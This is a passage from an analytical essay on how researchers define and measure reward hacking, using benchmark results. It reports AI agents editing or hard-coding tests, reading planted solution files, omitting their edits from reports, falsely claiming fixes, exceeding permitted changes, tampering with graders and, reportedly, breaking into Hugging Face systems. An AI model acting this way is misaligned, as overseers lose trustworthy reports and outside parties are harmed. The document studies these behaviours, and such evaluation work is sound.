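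With the strictest instructions, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell to 1 percent, from 92 percent with looser instructions. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the written task and also to pass all the tests, so when the two conflicted, a model that passed had obeyed only half of the request. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the researchers removed the demand to pass every test, so the contradictory request can't be the whole explanation.

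The verdicts are also less automatic than they seem. Zhong and colleagues removed 8.8 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks because the original fix or an empty one passed the altered tests. They did not make this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks. When they hid the tests from the models, almost no solutions passed. Most of those that did seemed to pass because the models had made their programs general enough to handle unexpected tests, which is hard to call cheating.

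In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant the exploits themselves. In their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a model has access to a small file system while it plays one of 21 text games. In some games, a file contains the solution or the program has a bug. For example, Wordle accepts guesses shorter than the required five letters and fills in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the model can find its opponent's private instructions or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent sees. Software flags a hack whenever the model reads one of these files, inserts text or uses a bug, so no judge has to interpret the model's behavior.

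Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate was 34.8 percent for exploiting the bugs but only 3.8 percent for altering what the opponent sees. Roth and colleagues admit that the prompts in their main comparison never forbid reading other files, that a model may open one out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. In the Tower of Hanoi, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which is also a common beginner's mistake. They answer that models often discuss the exploit in their reasoning and that a model that hacks once almost always does so again. This is good evidence that the behavior is deliberate, but a model can deliberately open a file that it believes it is allowed to open.

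In both studies, the benchmark's author takes the role of the designer. Roth and colleagues write that the "environment designer" defines the set of hacks, and Zhong and colleagues decided that the written task outranks the tests. However, Zhong and colleagues told the models this, so their verdict rests on an instruction that anyone can read. In TextArena, the author decides that the files are off limits, but agents aren't told unless the prompt mentions it. A benchmark author could settle the yellow gem case just as easily by adding "lines count" to the maze instructions, but the verdict would apply only to agents that received those instructions.

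### Requiring a solution to work on unseen inputs

Another proposed test is whether a solution would still work elsewhere. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave models a policy under which an approach is reward hacking if it "would not work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment". The study used nine programming problems with faulty tests, many of which reject correct answers that differ from a stored one. Depending on the condition, models received the policy, a tool for reporting a faulty test to a human, or both. Eight models made 360 attempts in total under each condition.

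Gomez counted a run as a hack if the model wrote expected answers into its program or edited the test files, whether or not its solution worked on unseen inputs. Independent checks found the submitted solution correct in 70 of the 95 runs with edited test files. The last column of the table subtracts those 70 runs from Gomez's counts.

| What the models received | Hacking, counted by act | Hacking, without edits that came with a correct solution |
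|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The policy and the reporting tool reduce hacking whether it is counted by acts, such as editing tests, or by the lack of a correct solution. With both the policy and the tool in place, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the share of problems solved barely changed. But the two standards classify many runs differently. Without the policy or the tool, 30 of 35 runs with edited test files produced a correct solution, and a programmer might describe some of those edits as repairing a broken test. The policy contains both standards, because it defines hacking by the lack of a correct, general solution and then forbids changing tests under any circumstances. Gomez chose to count acts because anyone can define them in advance, while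 verdicts on correctness depend on the checking program.

Unseen inputs are best at exposing fake solutions. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents visible tests of individual features and kept back tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. They measure reward hacking as

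gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, which deserves to be called gaming. But weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. A weak model may have tried to build a working database and failed to make its parts fit together. *SpecBench* counts this as gaming too, because the written task requires the features to work together.

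Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *OWE-Bench* but interpreted it differently. On 26 long engineering tasks, including designing an aircraft and speeding up a database, models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they had been given. The researchers call this a "deployment gap" and count hacking separately. The models also overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points, which suggests that many of them misjudged their work rather than knowingly submitting something hollow. *Countdown-Code* likewise separates reward hacking from solutions that merely fit the visible tests too closely.

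Working on unseen inputs is therefore a good standard for judging whether a result is genuine, but it doesn't reliably show whether a system gamed anything. It also requires someone to define "working". The boat's trick would earn points in any lagoon where targets reappear, and the chatbot's habit of agreeing with users would please many new ones.

### Judging what the system reports

An evaluator can judge whether a system was honest without knowing which solution the designer wanted, by comparing what the system did with what it said it did. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that "lying" is a better word than "reward hacking" for some of what language models do. A model that edits the chess file is being honest if it tells the user about the edit, but not if it announces a normal victory.

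By this standard, the runs with edited tests in Gomez's study look much worse. Only three of the 95 submitted answers mentioned the edit, including two of the 70 with a correct solution. Most of these models left the edit out, which is different from stating a falsehood. Whether an omission is dishonest depends on what the reader could expect to be told. Someone who relies on a test result would usually want to know that the model had changed the test, so the omission is a fault here, but that judgment rests on a norm about disclosure.

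A false report can also be sincere. In *INCIDENT-ARENA*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running software. In a special version of one task, an outside process restored the fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a check that had succeeded just before the fault returned. The researchers call these reports overconfident. To separate lies from mistakes, an evaluator needs evidence about what the system believed, which can be as hard to find as evidence about what a designer intended.

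Judges can agree well on whether a model concealed a hack. Hu and colleagues asked three language models to classify the reasoning before 491 confirmed hacks as open, hidden or disguised, and all three agreed on 92.3 percent. But openness varies greatly between models. In the same setting, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged 69.9 percent of its hacks in its reasoning, while Gemma 3 12B hid all of its own. Two models that hack equally often could therefore get very different counts of dishonest hacks. The honesty standard also can't be applied to the boat or the maze agent, because neither makes reports.

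### Judging harm and broken rules

Some behavior is wrong because of what it does to other people. According to Gomez, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 with tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting this, the agents looked for workarounds and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in wronged Hugging Face regardless of what OpenAI intended, just as the false tip about unsolved murders wasted or risked wasting detectives' time.

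Harm to outsiders is too narrow a standard to replace the four labels. The boat, the maze agent and the model playing chess harmed nobody. While Fu and colleagues were developing their tasks, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it instead of completing its assignment. Most people would call this hacking, although it affected no one outside the test. The standard is also too broad, because ordinary accidents cause harm.

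Rules can cover more cases, and software can often check them. Each task in *INCIDENT-ARENA* has a list of permitted changes. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed a setting that wasn't on the list or went beyond what the task allowed. Of the 439 runs with detailed records, the agent changed the wrong part of the system in 261 and changed the right setting by too much in 57. These counts required no judgment about the agents' motives. But because the researchers hid the checks from the agents, the counts don't show how many agents knew they were exceeding what the task allowed.

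Someone still has to write the rules and decide who must follow them. In the chess dispute, everyone knew the rules of the game but disagreed about whether they applied.

### Where evaluators draw the line

Evaluators with written definitions still have to decide how to treat borderline cases, and their counts can differ greatly as a result. Cole and colleagues define reward hacking as pursuing the score "without doing the intended engineering work". They count a trial only if the agent's commands show this purpose, but they don't require its written reasoning to confirm it, because the amount of reasoning shown varies widely between models. Language models reviewed all 2,912 trials, and the researchers checked each counted finding by hand.

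Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3 percent. In ten of these, the task was to write a program that turns unfamiliar engineering drawings into three-dimensional models, but the agents' programs returned copies of the worked examples. Cole and colleagues call these ten cases the least clear-cut, and excluding them lowers the count to 28, or 1.0 percent. The count of 38 leaves out 11 borderline cases, such as an agent that measured its progress with an edited copy of a checking program. Including those would raise the count to at most 49, or 1.7 percent. They recorded ambiguous specification gaming and false claims of success separately.

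All these rates are low, but whether the copied examples are counted affects which model looks worst. With them, Gemini 4 Argon has the most attempts, at 11. Without them, Beam 1.0 has the most, at nine, while Gemini 4 Argon has eight and Kimi K3.1 drops from three to none. The choice hardly affects the benchmark's main results, since only eight attempts earned any points and removing those points changed no model's rank.

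Fu and colleagues used a sliding scale. A language model read each trial and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counted as an attempt, which could include looking for solution files, and a score of at least 0.85 counted as an exploit, such as a temporary fix meant to satisfy the checks. They borrowed this approach from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), where 15 of 20 long programming tasks had at least one attempt and 10 had at least one exploit, but no exploit earned a reward. For *INCIDENT-ARENA*, four models judged the same 2,272 trials:

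| Judge | Flagged at 0.3 or higher | Flagged at 0.85 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The share of trials counted as suspicious ranges from zero to more than two thirds, depending on the judge and the threshold. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put only 51 percent of the trials in the same category, but they ranked the trials by suspicion in a very similar order (a correlation of 0.85), so they disagreed mostly about where suspicious behavior begins. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra, the most suspicious judge, for their main analysis and note that the comparison doesn't show which judge is most accurate.

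Agreement is higher when the test gives judges a clearer sign of failure. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data with planted shortcuts that raise the visible score but fail on hidden data. Its two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, with a kappa of 0.87, and on average found reward hacking in 57.1 percent. One task was to predict random coin flips, so any lasting success above 50 percent had to come from fitting the visible answers. On this task, one judge found hacking in 11.7 percent of runs and the other in 21.0 percent, and kappa fell to 0.52. Agents often read the answers, but under the judging instructions, this counted as hacking only if the final solution used them. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, reading a solution file counts as hacking by itself.

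A low kappa doesn't always mean that judges disagree much. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A high agreement rate can hide the fact that two judges never flag the same run. Suppose two judges read 100 runs and each flags a different one. They agree on 98 runs, but because both almost always answer "no violation", they would be expected to agree on 98.02 percent by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about −0.01. This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. The kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but about zero for rarer ones such as tampering with the system's configuration.

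### Which references have to be intentions

The four labels depend on intention to different degrees. Sycophancy about facts depends on it least, because the museum's hours are the same whatever a developer wanted. The dependence is greatest for goal misgeneralization, because in a new situation like the maze with the gem, an outcome can only be correct when judged against someone's wishes or a reward function that someone endorses.

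| Label | Reference it needs | Must this be an intention? | What survives without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A second reward that ranks some behaviors differently from the one the system optimizes | No, but someone must endorse the second reward before a low score on it counts as a failure | The finding that a system gained on R and lost on R′ |
| Specification gaming | A result the specification should have secured, or limits on how to reach it | Often, although a public rule or a further check on the result can take its place | Fake results, broken rules and false reports |
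| Goal misgeneralization | A goal that determines what should happen in the new situation | Yes, or a reward function that covers the situation and that someone endorses | A description of how the system generalized, such as by color more than by shape |
| Sycophancy | A fact, the available evidence, a neutral answer or the user's interest | Not on factual questions, but questions of taste or comfort require a view of what the reply is for | False or unjustified agreement, and verdicts that change with the person asking |
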